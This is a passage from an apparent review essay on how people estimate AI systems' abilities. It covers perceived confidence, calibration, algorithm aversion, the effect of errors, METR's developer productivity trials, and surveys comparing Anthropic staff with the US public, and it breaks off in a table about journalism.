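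The gap in favour of machines was widest at the start and shrank as participants watched, which suggests that they started with an assumption and partly corrected it. In a separate experiment, participants found the pattern themselves and then received advice. They changed their answer more often when contrary advice seemed to come from an algorithm than from a person.

The results for emotions were different, perhaps because people don't expect machines to be good at reading faces. There was no overall gap, but participants gave higher ratings to whichever they watched second, the human or the machine. Some said afterwards that the other people's choices had surprised them, so seeing human mistakes may have improved their opinion of the machine.

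The last experiment tested whether beliefs about accuracy could produce such a gap. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%, and saw whether each choice was correct. Then both algorithms were right 65% of the time, and participants no longer saw whether the choices were correct. They still rated the algorithm with the better earlier record as more confident (58.9 versus 55.1).

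This shows that beliefs about accuracy can change how confident identical behaviour looks, but they may not explain the whole gap in perceived confidence between machines and humans. A 25-point difference in past accuracy changed perceived confidence by less than four points, whereas the robot in the first experiment led by more than eight. If the relationship were proportional, participants would have had to believe that robots were more than 50 points more accurate than people to produce that lead. However, a lifetime's assumptions about machines may be stronger than a belief formed over 44 trials. Colombatto and Fleming suspect that a general tendency to see AI as confident also contributes.

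Perceived confidence differs from judged accuracy, since people can think that someone is very sure and also wrong. In these experiments, participants who saw an agent as more confident also tended to see it as more competent, though the relationship was only moderate. Participants rated the machine as more competent than the human in every experiment that compared the two, except the one on emotions.

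### Do prior beliefs explain the estimate?

These results support an objection to the idea that wording misleads people. Perhaps people already believe that AI is accurate before they read an answer, and would give high estimates even if the answer weren't fluent or confident.

Several studies found small effects or none, which fits this objection. In *Critical or Compliant?*, a confident tone left trust unchanged. In Mao, Shi and colleagues' *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), giving reasons for its output did not reliably make an assistant on a Reddit page seem more intelligent. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), high-confidence labels raised the perceived accuracy of answers only from 3.62 to 3.77. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), high AI certainty raised people's confidence in their own decisions by only about 0.2 to 0.4 points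 out of seven. Even well-placed hedges in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* lowered people's estimates that the AI was correct by only 17 points, though they lowered its perceived confidence by 50.

But prior belief can't explain why the same people in Steyvers and colleagues' study gave different estimates for different wordings of the same model's answers. A belief about AI in general would raise all of those estimates alike. This suggests that prior belief largely sets the starting point, and wording then moves people's estimates up or down from it. Prior beliefs don't always raise the starting point. *Beyond "Made with AI"* cites experiments by Altay and Gilardi in which labelling news headlines as AI-generated made people think them less accurate, even when they were true.

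Differences in experimental design may explain why tone seems to have a strong effect in some studies and a weak one in others. Steyvers and colleagues showed each reader a mix of confident and uncertain answers, so the contrast was easy to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, each reader saw only one explanation, with nothing to compare it to. If contrast matters, a chatbot that always sounds confident might gain little credibility from its tone, and one that occasionally hedged would lose credibility mainly on the answers it hedged. Its users would still get no warning about wrong answers it didn't hedge.

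An experiment would have to vary both influences to compare them properly. Researchers could tell some readers that a model gets 60% of such questions right and others that it gets 90% right, show each group confident and hesitant versions of the same answers, and ask readers for the percentage chance that each answer is correct.

### Does current models' stated confidence match their accuracy?

Whether readers should rely on a model's tone depends on how well it indicates accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current commercial models, like people, were overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and were underconfident on the easiest ones. Reasoning models gave more finely graded confidence estimates.

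*ConfidenceBench* (July 2026) asked 15 models 200 questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Several models got a reasonable share of answers right but still scored worse than a baseline that guessed at random and stated its confidence accordingly.

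For example, suppose someone guesses among four options and gives 25% confidence each time. They would score about 0.19. A model that is right 60% of the time but always gives 95% confidence would score 0.36, which is worse, because each confident mistake adds a large penalty.

The best models did much better than that. Two had lower Brier scores than the human tester, and Claude Opus 4.6 stated clearly different confidence in its right and wrong answers. More reasoning and larger models generally helped, but the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. Newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones either, so users can't assume that an upgrade makes a model's stated confidence more reliable.

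Readers who took such statements of confidence at face value would overestimate models on hard questions, where readers are least able to check the answer, and underestimate them on the easiest ones. In ordinary use, people seldom ask a model for a percentage, so they have only the tone of its reply to go by. A model that gives a reasonable percentage when asked may still word its doubtful answers as confidently as its good ones.

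## How much does an error lower the estimate, and does the kind of error matter?

A user who catches an AI system's mistake has direct evidence of its performance, which its speed and tone can't provide. The best-known study of how people use such evidence, *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), is older than today's chatbots. It found that people lost confidence in a statistical model after seeing its forecasts, and often preferred a human who forecast worse.

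In the first of their five studies, 361 people used application details, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how successful business students had been compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same details. Some participants saw 15 of the model's predictions and the true results, some made 15 predictions themselves, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay for predictions about ten more students would depend on their own predictions or the model's.

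Participants who had seen the model's predictions were much less likely to choose it. Their confidence in it averaged 2.5 to 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 to 3.2 among the others. Seeing their own predictions fail didn't reliably lower people's confidence in themselves, although their errors were larger than the model's. Seeing the model's predictions also made people less likely to choose it when the alternative was another participant's predictions. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better.

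These people chose badly, but they may not have underestimated the model. Its predictions missed a student's true rank by about 22 percentile points on average, and a prediction earned a dollar only if it came within five. The model's predictions would have earned $1.78 out of a possible $10, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own. Anyone who had expected much more from the model was right to lose confidence in it. Their mistake was in how they compared the model with the human. After seeing the model's predictions, people were about equally confident in both, but they usually chose the human.

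### Algorithm appreciation

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice that the answer was 163 pounds, and guessed again. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, and those who thought it came from other people moved 30%. The true weight was 164 pounds, so both groups should have moved further. Logg and colleagues also asked other researchers to predict the outcome of a similar experiment, and those researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

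The two findings are compatible, because the people guessing weights hadn't seen the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the earlier studies also tended to choose the model if they hadn't seen it perform. People seem to start with high expectations of algorithms and lower them when they see errors.

Researchers also use "algorithm aversion" in different ways, which makes the meta-analyses harder to interpret. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some apply it only when the algorithm is recognisably the best option, and others apply it to any general disapproval of algorithms. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. This means a randomly chosen reaction to AI would be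 less favourable than a randomly chosen reaction to the alternative about 56% of the time. They think the aversion depends strongly on context and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. MIT Sloan reports that another meta-analysis, of more than 160 studies, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't call for a personal approach. Both analyses cover attitudes to AI in general, so they can't show how much a single error matters.

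Experiments on errors disagree about whether people judge machines more harshly than people. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, told participants that a college admissions officer or an algorithm had failed to identify 16 of 30 students who would not graduate. If people normally did this job, participants rated the seriousness of the error at 5.0 out of 6 for the algorithm and 4.2 for the officer. If algorithms normally did it, the ratings were 4.9 and 4.6. The harsher judgement of algorithms therefore seems to be partly a reaction to whichever option is unusual, and it may fade as AI becomes routine.

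In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023), 87 people decided how high to stack sandbags against a flood, with advice from an algorithm or a human expert. The first piece of advice was very bad and the next nine were good. After the bad advice, people didn't turn away from the algorithm more than from the expert, and their use of the algorithm's advice then grew faster than their use of the expert's. The sample was small, and the screen always showed the adviser's average past error, so participants could tell that the bad forecast was unusual. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* found that the size of the error also matters, as the aversion disappeared when the AI's error became smaller.

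### How much does each further error cost?

In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, the 577 participants saw an AI tool fail at one, three or five of ten diagrams, then bid to use it. The success rates in the last column are the mean bids divided by the 50-cent prize, which assumes that people are indifferent to risk.

| Failures seen | Success rate seen | Mean bid | Success rate implied by the bid |
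|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 27 cents | 54% |
| 3 in 10 | 70% | 24 cents | 48% |
| 5 in 10 | 50% | 21 cents | 42% |

More failures reliably lowered the bids, but not by much. The success rate people saw fell by 40 points from the top row to the bottom, while the rate implied by their bids fell by only 12, so the bids were furthest below the tool's record when that record was best. A dislike of gambling could explain why all the bids were low, but it doesn't easily explain why they were so close together. People may have relied heavily on what they already thought of AI. Someone who gave their earlier opinion as much weight as 23 observed diagrams would respond about this weakly to ten new ones.

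Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, also varied the number of errors. In each of 60 rounds, participants saw a simulated AI's answer to a question and its stated confidence, decided whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on that decision and then learned the truth. After ten ordinary rounds, some people saw a run of wrong answers with high stated confidence. One such error had no statistically reliable effect on bets. In the last 20 rounds, bets averaged 6.8 cents among people who had seen no such errors, 5.9 cents after three and 5.3 cents after five. Seven or nine errors did not lower them further.

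### Errors on easy tasks

People might treat an error on an easy task as a sign of low ability, as the theory of human projection predicts, or they might just be more likely to notice it. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence for the second explanation. Participants read 30 sentences from shoppers' descriptions of a jacket or a laptop, each with a label naming one of the two products. A request for a hood and plenty of pockets obviously describes a jacket, whereas "I am going to buy a new cheap one" could describe either. For three groups of 45 people, the labels were right 73% of the time, but the eight errors fell on different kinds of sentence in each group. Participants marked each label as right or wrong without feedback, then estimated the overall accuracy.

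| Sentences with the wrong labels | Labels participants agreed with | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64% | 66% |
| Difficult | 79% | 73% |
| Nearly impossible | 86% | 78% |

Errors on easy sentences led to the lowest estimates. People in that group thought 64% of the labels were right and estimated 66% accuracy, so they were counting the errors they could see, without adding a penalty for silly mistakes. People in the other groups missed many errors, and some said they had accepted the label when in doubt. Participants didn't know whether a person or a machine had chosen the labels, so the study can't show that people judge AI differently from how they judge other people.

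Anthis and colleagues removed this difference in visibility by showing everyone which diagrams had failed. They expected failures on simple diagrams to lower bids more than failures on complex ones, but the two groups' bids (23 and 25 cents) did not differ reliably. This gap was no larger among people who had seen several errors than among those who had seen one. The results do not rule out a larger drop for simple diagrams of up to about three cents, roughly the amount by which two additional errors lowered bids.

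The researchers also tested whether a given number of failures on simple diagrams was at least as damaging as that number plus two on complex ones, allowing a margin of five cents. Three simple failures passed this test against five complex ones, but one narrowly missed against three. Even passing is weak evidence, because the margin was wider than the usual effect of two extra errors.

Failures on simple diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI more than failures on complex ones, but the difference was 0.09 points and was significant only on a one-sided test. In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned in advance, they looked at people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. When the tool failed on five simple diagrams, these people bid nine cents less than people who followed AI more closely. They also bid less than similar people who had seen it fail on five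 complex diagrams. Perhaps those who follow AI have already heard that it makes silly mistakes. Another experiment would need to confirm these differences in bids.

To explain the main result, Anthis and colleagues distinguish alignment, which is how closely a tool's strengths and weaknesses match what a person expected, from clarity, which is how certain the person is about them. A tool that fails on simple diagrams has poor alignment, but participants could see the pattern as easily as if it had failed on complex ones. If people mainly care about clarity, they should bid about the same in both cases. The researchers propose testing this with random errors or with errors whose cause is hard to spot, such as an unusual character in a label. They expect such errors to reduce use more than errors that follow a clear but surprising pattern.

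The null result might also come from averaging bids across eight diagrams, which ranged from simple to complex. Someone who had learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams should have bid less for those and more for the complex ones, leaving the average about the same.

### Confident errors

In the main experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, five confident errors in a row lowered the average bet from seven cents to five. People also became worse at telling whether the AI was right, judging correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89% in the group that saw no such errors. Another group saw five correct answers with low stated confidence. Their bets fell less, and they went on to earn 4.2 cents a round, compared with 4.0 cents after confident errors and 5.2 cents in the group that saw neither.

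People bet less because the AI's confidence didn't match its accuracy, not just because it gave wrong answers. The AI normally got 30% of questions wrong, so people in the comparison group saw about 18 errors in 60 rounds, nearly all of them with low or middling confidence. Their bets still rose as they learned to use the confidence figures. A bet in this game measures how sure people are that they can tell a right answer from a wrong one, so someone who is certain that the AI is wrong should also bet the full ten cents. The lower bets therefore show that people had stopped relying on the confidence figures, but not necessarily that they thought the AI was less accurate.

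Bets did not recover over the remaining 45 rounds, although the confidence figures were informative again. People's decisions did improve. Those who had seen nine confident errors decided correctly 72% of the time up to round 40 and 84% of the time after it. They had relearned how to interpret the AI's confidence but were still cautious about betting on it. The session took less than seven minutes on average, so it can't show how long such caution would last in ordinary use.

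A chatbot's confident error may be a hallucination, which is invented information presented as fact. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) sorted users' reactions to different errors by theme. Distrust appeared in 17.5% of reactions to a hallucination and 9.2% of reactions to an ordinary factual error. About 15% of reactions to a hallucination mentioned using the chatbot differently in future, and 20% expressed acceptance that AI can make mistakes. *The guarded engagement loop* similarly argues that users of language models may change how they use them after an error instead of abandoning them. A study that only lets people accept or reject a system would not detect this change.

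### Early errors and first impressions

An early error may lower the estimate for longer than a late one. *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description* (Chu, Karcz and colleagues, 2025) reviews several experiments on this. In one, early errors lowered people's reliance on a system for the rest of the task, while later errors lowered it only briefly. In another, people who first saw the weaknesses of a video recognition system relied more on themselves than on the system. In a third, which used an arthropod identification task, the order of errors affected only people with some knowledge of the subject, perhaps because the others couldn't recognise the errors.

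If a system doesn't change, the order of its errors shouldn't affect people's final estimate of it, so a lasting penalty for early errors is a misjudgement. But the evidence that early errors are worse is mixed. In the flood experiment, the only bad forecast came first, and people still came to use the algorithm's advice more. In the betting game, the confident errors came after ten ordinary rounds, and their effect lasted.

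People can also form a first impression of a system before it makes any error. Chu and colleagues gave 42 students feedback on a practice job interview, which the students were told came from an AI but which actually came from researchers. Some students read that a graduate student had built a basic model, and others read that Meta had built an advanced one. Those who believed the model was advanced scored their own answers closer to the system's scores and changed their earlier scores more to match, but they did not reliably report more trust in the system. Someone with a good first impression of a system may therefore be slower to decide that a disagreement is the system's mistake.

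### When should one error change the estimate sharply?

How much an error should lower a person's estimate depends on how firmly they held it. Suppose someone expects a system to succeed 90% of the time, about as firmly as if they had seen it succeed in nine of ten attempts. One more failure should lower the estimate to 9/11, or about 82%. If they held it as firmly as if they had seen 90 successes in 100 attempts, the failure should lower it only to 90/101, or about 89%.

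An error can lower the estimate much more for someone who thinks that software either works or is broken. Suppose they are 90% sure that a system works, and expect it to succeed 99% of the time if it works and half the time if it is broken. Their estimate of its success rate is then 94%. After one failure, the probability that the system works is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.05) = 15%, and the estimate drops to 57%. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes a similar belief, the "perfect automation schema", which leads people to take any error as proof that a system is fundamentally inadequate. The reasoning in the example is sound, but the starting belief fits language models poorly, because they can be very useful and still fail now and then.

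An error should also lower the estimate more if it is likely to happen again. A tired accountant who adds up a column wrongly will probably get it right tomorrow, but a program with a faulty formula will repeat the mistake until someone fixes it. Language models can fail in either way, so asking the same question again, or a close variant of it, helps show which kind of error it was.

It is harder to say how much an error on one kind of task should lower the estimate for other kinds. When Dhuliawala and colleagues put confident errors only in maths questions or only in trivia questions, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected kind and by 0.53 cents on the other. Some carry-over is reasonable, because a fault in how a system states its confidence could affect both kinds, and participants could not have known that the researchers had confined it to one.

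Even a justified sharp cut in the estimate may not be a good reason to give up the system. An error might reasonably lower someone's estimate from 90% to 70%, but giving up the system would still be a mistake if the alternative is right 60% of the time and costs as much. The participants who rejected the statistical model in favour of worse human forecasts made this mistake.

### Failures that go viral

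Many people see AI errors in screenshots and videos rather than in their own use. Well-known examples include miscounting the letters in a common word and giving the wrong answer to a reworded version of a familiar riddle. Letter counting is an odd test of general ability because language models process text in chunks that often contain several letters. A failure shows that the model can't be relied on to count letters, but it is weak evidence about how well the model can summarise a report.

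The videos of ChatGPT's voice mode that Karpathy mentioned in 2026 are a more recent case. They showed a real weakness of the product, but voice mode ran on a much older model than OpenAI's best. Viewers who judged the best AI by these videos would have badly underestimated it.

*Humanity's First Exam* shows that current models still make simple mistakes, though not often: the top models made few errors on its elementary prompts. If a thousand people each tried one such prompt, they would get about 30 failures at a success rate of 97% and about 200 at 80%, and any of these could go viral. A viral clip is almost certain in both cases, so viewers can infer very little from it about which rate is correct. They would learn more if the person who posted it gave the model, its settings and the number of attempts it took to get the failure.

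## Do experience and expertise correct the estimate?

People who study AI or use it every day have much more evidence about it than someone who has only seen a clip of a chatbot's silly mistake. Whether they estimate its abilities more accurately depends on what they have learned. A machine-learning researcher knows how AI systems work but may speak only one language. A translator knows the task and can tell a good translation from a bad one, but may not know how models are trained. Someone who has checked a hundred of a model's translations against the originals knows how that model behaves in use.

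Weizenbaum expected people to stop overrating ELIZA once someone explained how it worked. Such explanations are less useful with current models, because a person who knows that a model learned to predict words can't infer from that how often it will translate a contract correctly.

### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

METR ran a trial with people who knew their tasks extremely well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The 16 programmers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the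 best models at the time.

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, their final estimate was 22 percentage points too favourable.

The programmers were wrong about the difference AI would make, but they were much better at judging which tasks would take longest. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for those without.

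The programmers had little chance to notice their mistake during the trial. A programmer who finishes a task with AI knows how long it took, but not how long it would have taken without it. In screen recordings, programmers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and reviewing output. They accepted less than 44% of what the AI produced, and most reported making major changes to its code. Becker and colleagues also had early evidence that AI agents could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation or important tests. Someone who sees the core of a fix within minutes may easily overlook the time it takes to finish the rest.

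Practice with the tool didn't clearly help either. Programmers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as the others, and the slowdown didn't clearly shrink over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Becker and colleagues think that excessive optimism contributed to the slowdown. The programmers could choose not to use AI even on tasks that allowed it, so those with accurate expectations could have avoided much of the lost time.

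AI slowed the programmers down more on tasks they knew better, and they said their experience made it hard for AI to help them. The result might differ for people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

### METR's follow-ups in 2026

METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. For the new programmers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

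METR thinks these figures probably understate the saving, because the people and tasks likely to benefit most were missing. More programmers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One programmer avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and people who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to record their time.

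METR's argument assumes that programmers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. A blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives this some support. AI cut completion time by an estimated 12% on tasks that programmers had expected it to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. Programmers may therefore know roughly where AI helps, even when they misjudge how much.

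The research group Epoch AI looked for evidence of faster work in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It used three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each accepted change. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. Nobody could do that without AI, so this suggests a real gain in speed if the models' estimates are roughly right. However, the evidence comes from one project, run by a company that makes AI coding tools, and more code isn't always more valuable.

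The 19% slowdown was therefore measured with old tools. METR thinks AI was probably helping programmers more by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

In the second follow-up, a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers to estimate the effect themselves. The median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, even though the project hardly needs one.

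Looking back to March 2025, the respondents also gave a median estimate of a 1.3-fold increase in value. The programmers in the first trial had believed they were about 1.25 times as fast with AI (1 / 0.80), but they were actually about 0.84 times as fast (1 / 1.19). The comparison is rough because the groups were different and one estimated value while the other estimated speed. Still, the respondents' estimate is closer to what the programmers believed than to what METR measured.

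METR has other reasons to suspect exaggeration. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change. The sample also isn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

METR's own staff reported smaller increases in value than any other group in the survey. They may have corrected their estimates because they knew about the first trial, or they may have overcorrected. Their work may also be less suited to AI. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If that explanation is right, reading about other people's measured results improved the staff's estimates more than dozens of hours with the tool improved those of the programmers in the trial. But nobody has timed the staff's work with and without AI, so their lower estimates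 could still be wrong.

### Test scores with ChatGPT

People can also overestimate how well they have done with an AI system's help. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes two experiments on this by Daniela Fernandes and colleagues at Aalto University in Finland. In the first, 246 people answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the admission test for US law schools, and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each question. On average they got about 13 right, roughly three more than an earlier group got without AI, but they thought they had got about 17.

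ChatGPT alone scored higher than the people who used it, because they sometimes rejected its good answers as well as accepting bad ones. An estimate of 17 was therefore closer to ChatGPT's score alone than to the participants' scores with it, so making that estimate is not quite the same as overestimating ChatGPT.

The second experiment, with 452 people, compared a group using ChatGPT with a group working alone, and offered participants a bonus for estimating their own scores correctly. The ChatGPT group again scored higher and again overestimated its scores. People working alone also overestimated their scores, especially those who scored lowest, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. In the ChatGPT group, weak and strong performers overestimated their scores by similar amounts.

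The errors may be similar partly because many participants submitted the same model's answers. According to HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an announcement of the research, most people rarely sent more than one prompt per question. They often copied in the question and accepted the reply. Someone who does this has little basis for telling which answers are wrong, and participants were highly confident whether they were right or wrong.

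AI literacy, meaning knowledge of how AI works and how to use it, did not help. Participants who reported more technical understanding were more confident in their answers but less accurate about their scores. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, concluded that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", but the experiments don't establish that literacy is the cause. HIIT describes these participants as people who considered themselves more AI literate, and people who overrate their knowledge may also overrate their test scores. An objective test of AI knowledge would help separate the two explanations.

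People who use AI don't always overrate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. On average, they guessed too low, by 0.93 questions in the group that had worked without AI and 0.53 in the group that had only used AI. The differences between the groups could be due to chance. Unlike participants in the Aalto experiments, these people were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

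### Anthropic's staff and the American public

If using AI constantly gives people a more accurate view of it, the staff of an AI company should be especially well informed. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of Anthropic's staff with those of US adults. It found that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI could by then do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of US workers.

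PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, describes the two surveys. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and weighted their answers to match the population. Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its own staff that month and did not weight their answers. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery.

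According to PyTorchKR, the two groups have similar views of what AI can do now and disagree mainly about the future. If so, the staff's greater experience has not given them a very different view of present capability. The survey did not compare either group's answers with AI's measured performance on the eight tasks, so both groups could be wrong.

The survey also let US adults, but not staff, answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% of the adults did so, depending on the question, and the researchers left them out of the results for that question. Staff could only skip a question. If the question about a Nobel-level discovery fell within that range, the 39% who expected one would be only 31% to 34% of all the adults asked. The similarity in views of the present also applies only to members of the public who gave an opinion.

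The two groups also disagree about how much time AI saves today. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of the staff. This may reflect a real difference in use. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The company was also producing more code per person and closing more sales per salesperson, and individual employees' output rose as they adopted new tools.

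Those results make it likely that AI helps the staff, but not that it makes most of them four times as fast. The staff's figures are self-reports, like those of METR's programmers. The researchers fed each person's answers into an economic model, which predicted median US growth of 5.4% in 2030 from the public's answers and 17.1% from the staff's. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to that gap, and experienced users have badly misjudged their time savings before.

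The staff's optimism may have causes other than experience. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply for a job at an AI company. Staff may also have a financial interest in that progress. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a trillion-dollar public company and mentions "IPO hopefuls" in its workforce. An employee whose savings depend on AI's success has a reason to believe in it, even when answering an internal poll honestly.

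The difference is not unique to Anthropic, however. In surveys from 2024, Pew Research Center (2025) found that AI experts were far more positive than the public about AI's potential. But selection could affect this result too, because the experts chose to work on AI. Asking new employees about their expectations when they join and again a year later would show how much their views change with experience.

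It is too early to know which group is right about 2030. In August 2026, AI solved major open problems in mathematics, which makes a Nobel-level discovery seem more plausible, although many scientific discoveries also require experiments. The public may also be starting to find one more plausible. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, the share expecting such a discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%.

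### How accurate are expert forecasts?

Expectations about 2030 can't be checked yet, but expert forecasts of the result of METR's first trial can. Becker and colleagues described the trial in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies. The experts then predicted how AI would affect the time the programmers took, and could earn up to $50 or $100 for accuracy.

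| Who made the estimate | Estimated change in time with AI | Distance from the measured change (19% more) |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% less | 58 points |
| Machine-learning experts | 38% less | 57 points |
| Programmers, before the tasks | 24% less | 43 points |
| Programmers, after the tasks | 20% less | 39 points |

The machine-learning experts forecast no better than the economists, so knowing how AI works made almost no difference here. The programmers, who knew the tasks, were more accurate than either group. They may also have been helped by forecasting each of their own tasks separately, while the experts had to predict an average for other people's work.

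The experts' forecasts were reasonable in light of earlier research. Becker and colleagues cite two experiments in which AI sped up programmers by 21% and 56%, and the experts' predictions fall almost exactly halfway between these figures. In one of them, the programmers had to build a basic web server, a small task that needed no knowledge of an existing project. If the experts relied on such results, their mistake was to assume that the same speedups would apply to large, mature projects.

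The forecasts also look less wrong for later tools. In METR's second experiment, the confidence interval for returning programmers extended to 38% less time, the same reduction that machine-learning experts had predicted for the first experiment. Their forecast was far too optimistic for early 2025, but it may have been only somewhat too optimistic for the end of that year.

All these forecasts concern a single trial, in which the experts' forecasts were too high. They can't show how often experts overestimate or underestimate AI in general. A fair record would need to include many forecasts, each with a date and a measurable outcome, and count errors in both directions. It would also need to separate forecasts of capability from forecasts of usefulness.

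Some newer forecasts will soon be easier to score. Half of the US adults in the Anthropic survey answered questions about 2027 instead of 2030. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent expects that in March 2027 AI will make their work 2.5 times as valuable as it would be without AI. METR would like to survey the same people again, which would show whether their later reports match their predictions. But if people exaggerate the benefit both times, the two figures could match and both be too high.

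### Feedback or mere use?

People learn about an AI system when they find out how well it did. Participants learned from immediate feedback in both Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game and Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment with colour-coded maths problems.

METR's programmers had much more experience, and other people usually reviewed their code. They could learn from these reviews whether the code was good, but not how long it would have taken to write without AI. They kept overestimating the time saved, as people also did on much simpler tasks. To correct an estimate, feedback probably has to be about the thing that people are estimating. A user who learns that 90% of a model's answers are right has good evidence of its accuracy, but none about whether checking those answers takes longer than doing the work alone.

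Using AI can even give people misleading feedback. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews research on how people judge their own abilities when they use AI. In one experiment with 994 students, practice scores rose by 48% among those with a GPT-4 tutor, but on a later test without AI they did 17% worse than students who had never had the tutor. A student judging by the practice scores would have concluded that the tutoring was working.

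Koch uses a theoretical model to predict that people are less likely to confuse the quality of AI-assisted work with their own understanding if they have expertise in the subject, outside feedback or time to reflect. METR's study of programmers shows that experts can still misjudge how much time AI saves.

Expertise may still encourage people to check what AI produces. Koch cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those who were more confident in their own abilities said they evaluated AI output more actively, while those who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking. But confidence isn't the same as expertise. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment with 249 people, those who overestimated their own reasoning relied too little on an AI system's advice. A tutorial improved their estimates of themselves, but it may also have made some of them think they were better than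 the AI.

Encouraging people to reflect may not be enough either. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, metacognitive feedback, which is feedback about people's own thinking, did not significantly improve their predictions of their test scores.

These studies best support checking results against the truth as a way to correct estimates. There is little evidence that general knowledge of AI helps, and hours of use seem to help only if users find out when they were wrong. The most reliable way to check time savings is to do some randomly chosen tasks without AI and compare the times, which many programmers in METR's second experiment didn't want to do.

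Checking a model's accuracy is easier for someone who knows the task. A translator could go through 20 of a model's translations and count the acceptable ones, which someone who didn't know both languages couldn't do. If 14 were acceptable, the best estimate of the model's success rate would be 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The translator would need to check more translations to narrow this range, and to start again when a new model replaced the old one.

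## How journalists judge and describe what AI can do

Reporters on deadline rarely have time to check a model's work item by item. Most stories about what AI can do are based on a company's announcement, a demonstration, a benchmark score, an expert's opinion or a short trial by the reporter. Each of these reveals different traits of the system.

| What the reporter has | Speed | Fluency | Confidence | Errors |
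|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company announcement | Only if the company mentions it | In examples the company chose | The company's, not the model's | Only those the company discloses |
| Demonstration | Visible, unless someone edited the recording | Visible | Visible | Rare, because the presenter picks the tasks |
| Benchmark score | Usually hidden | Hidden | Usually hidden | Counted, but not shown |
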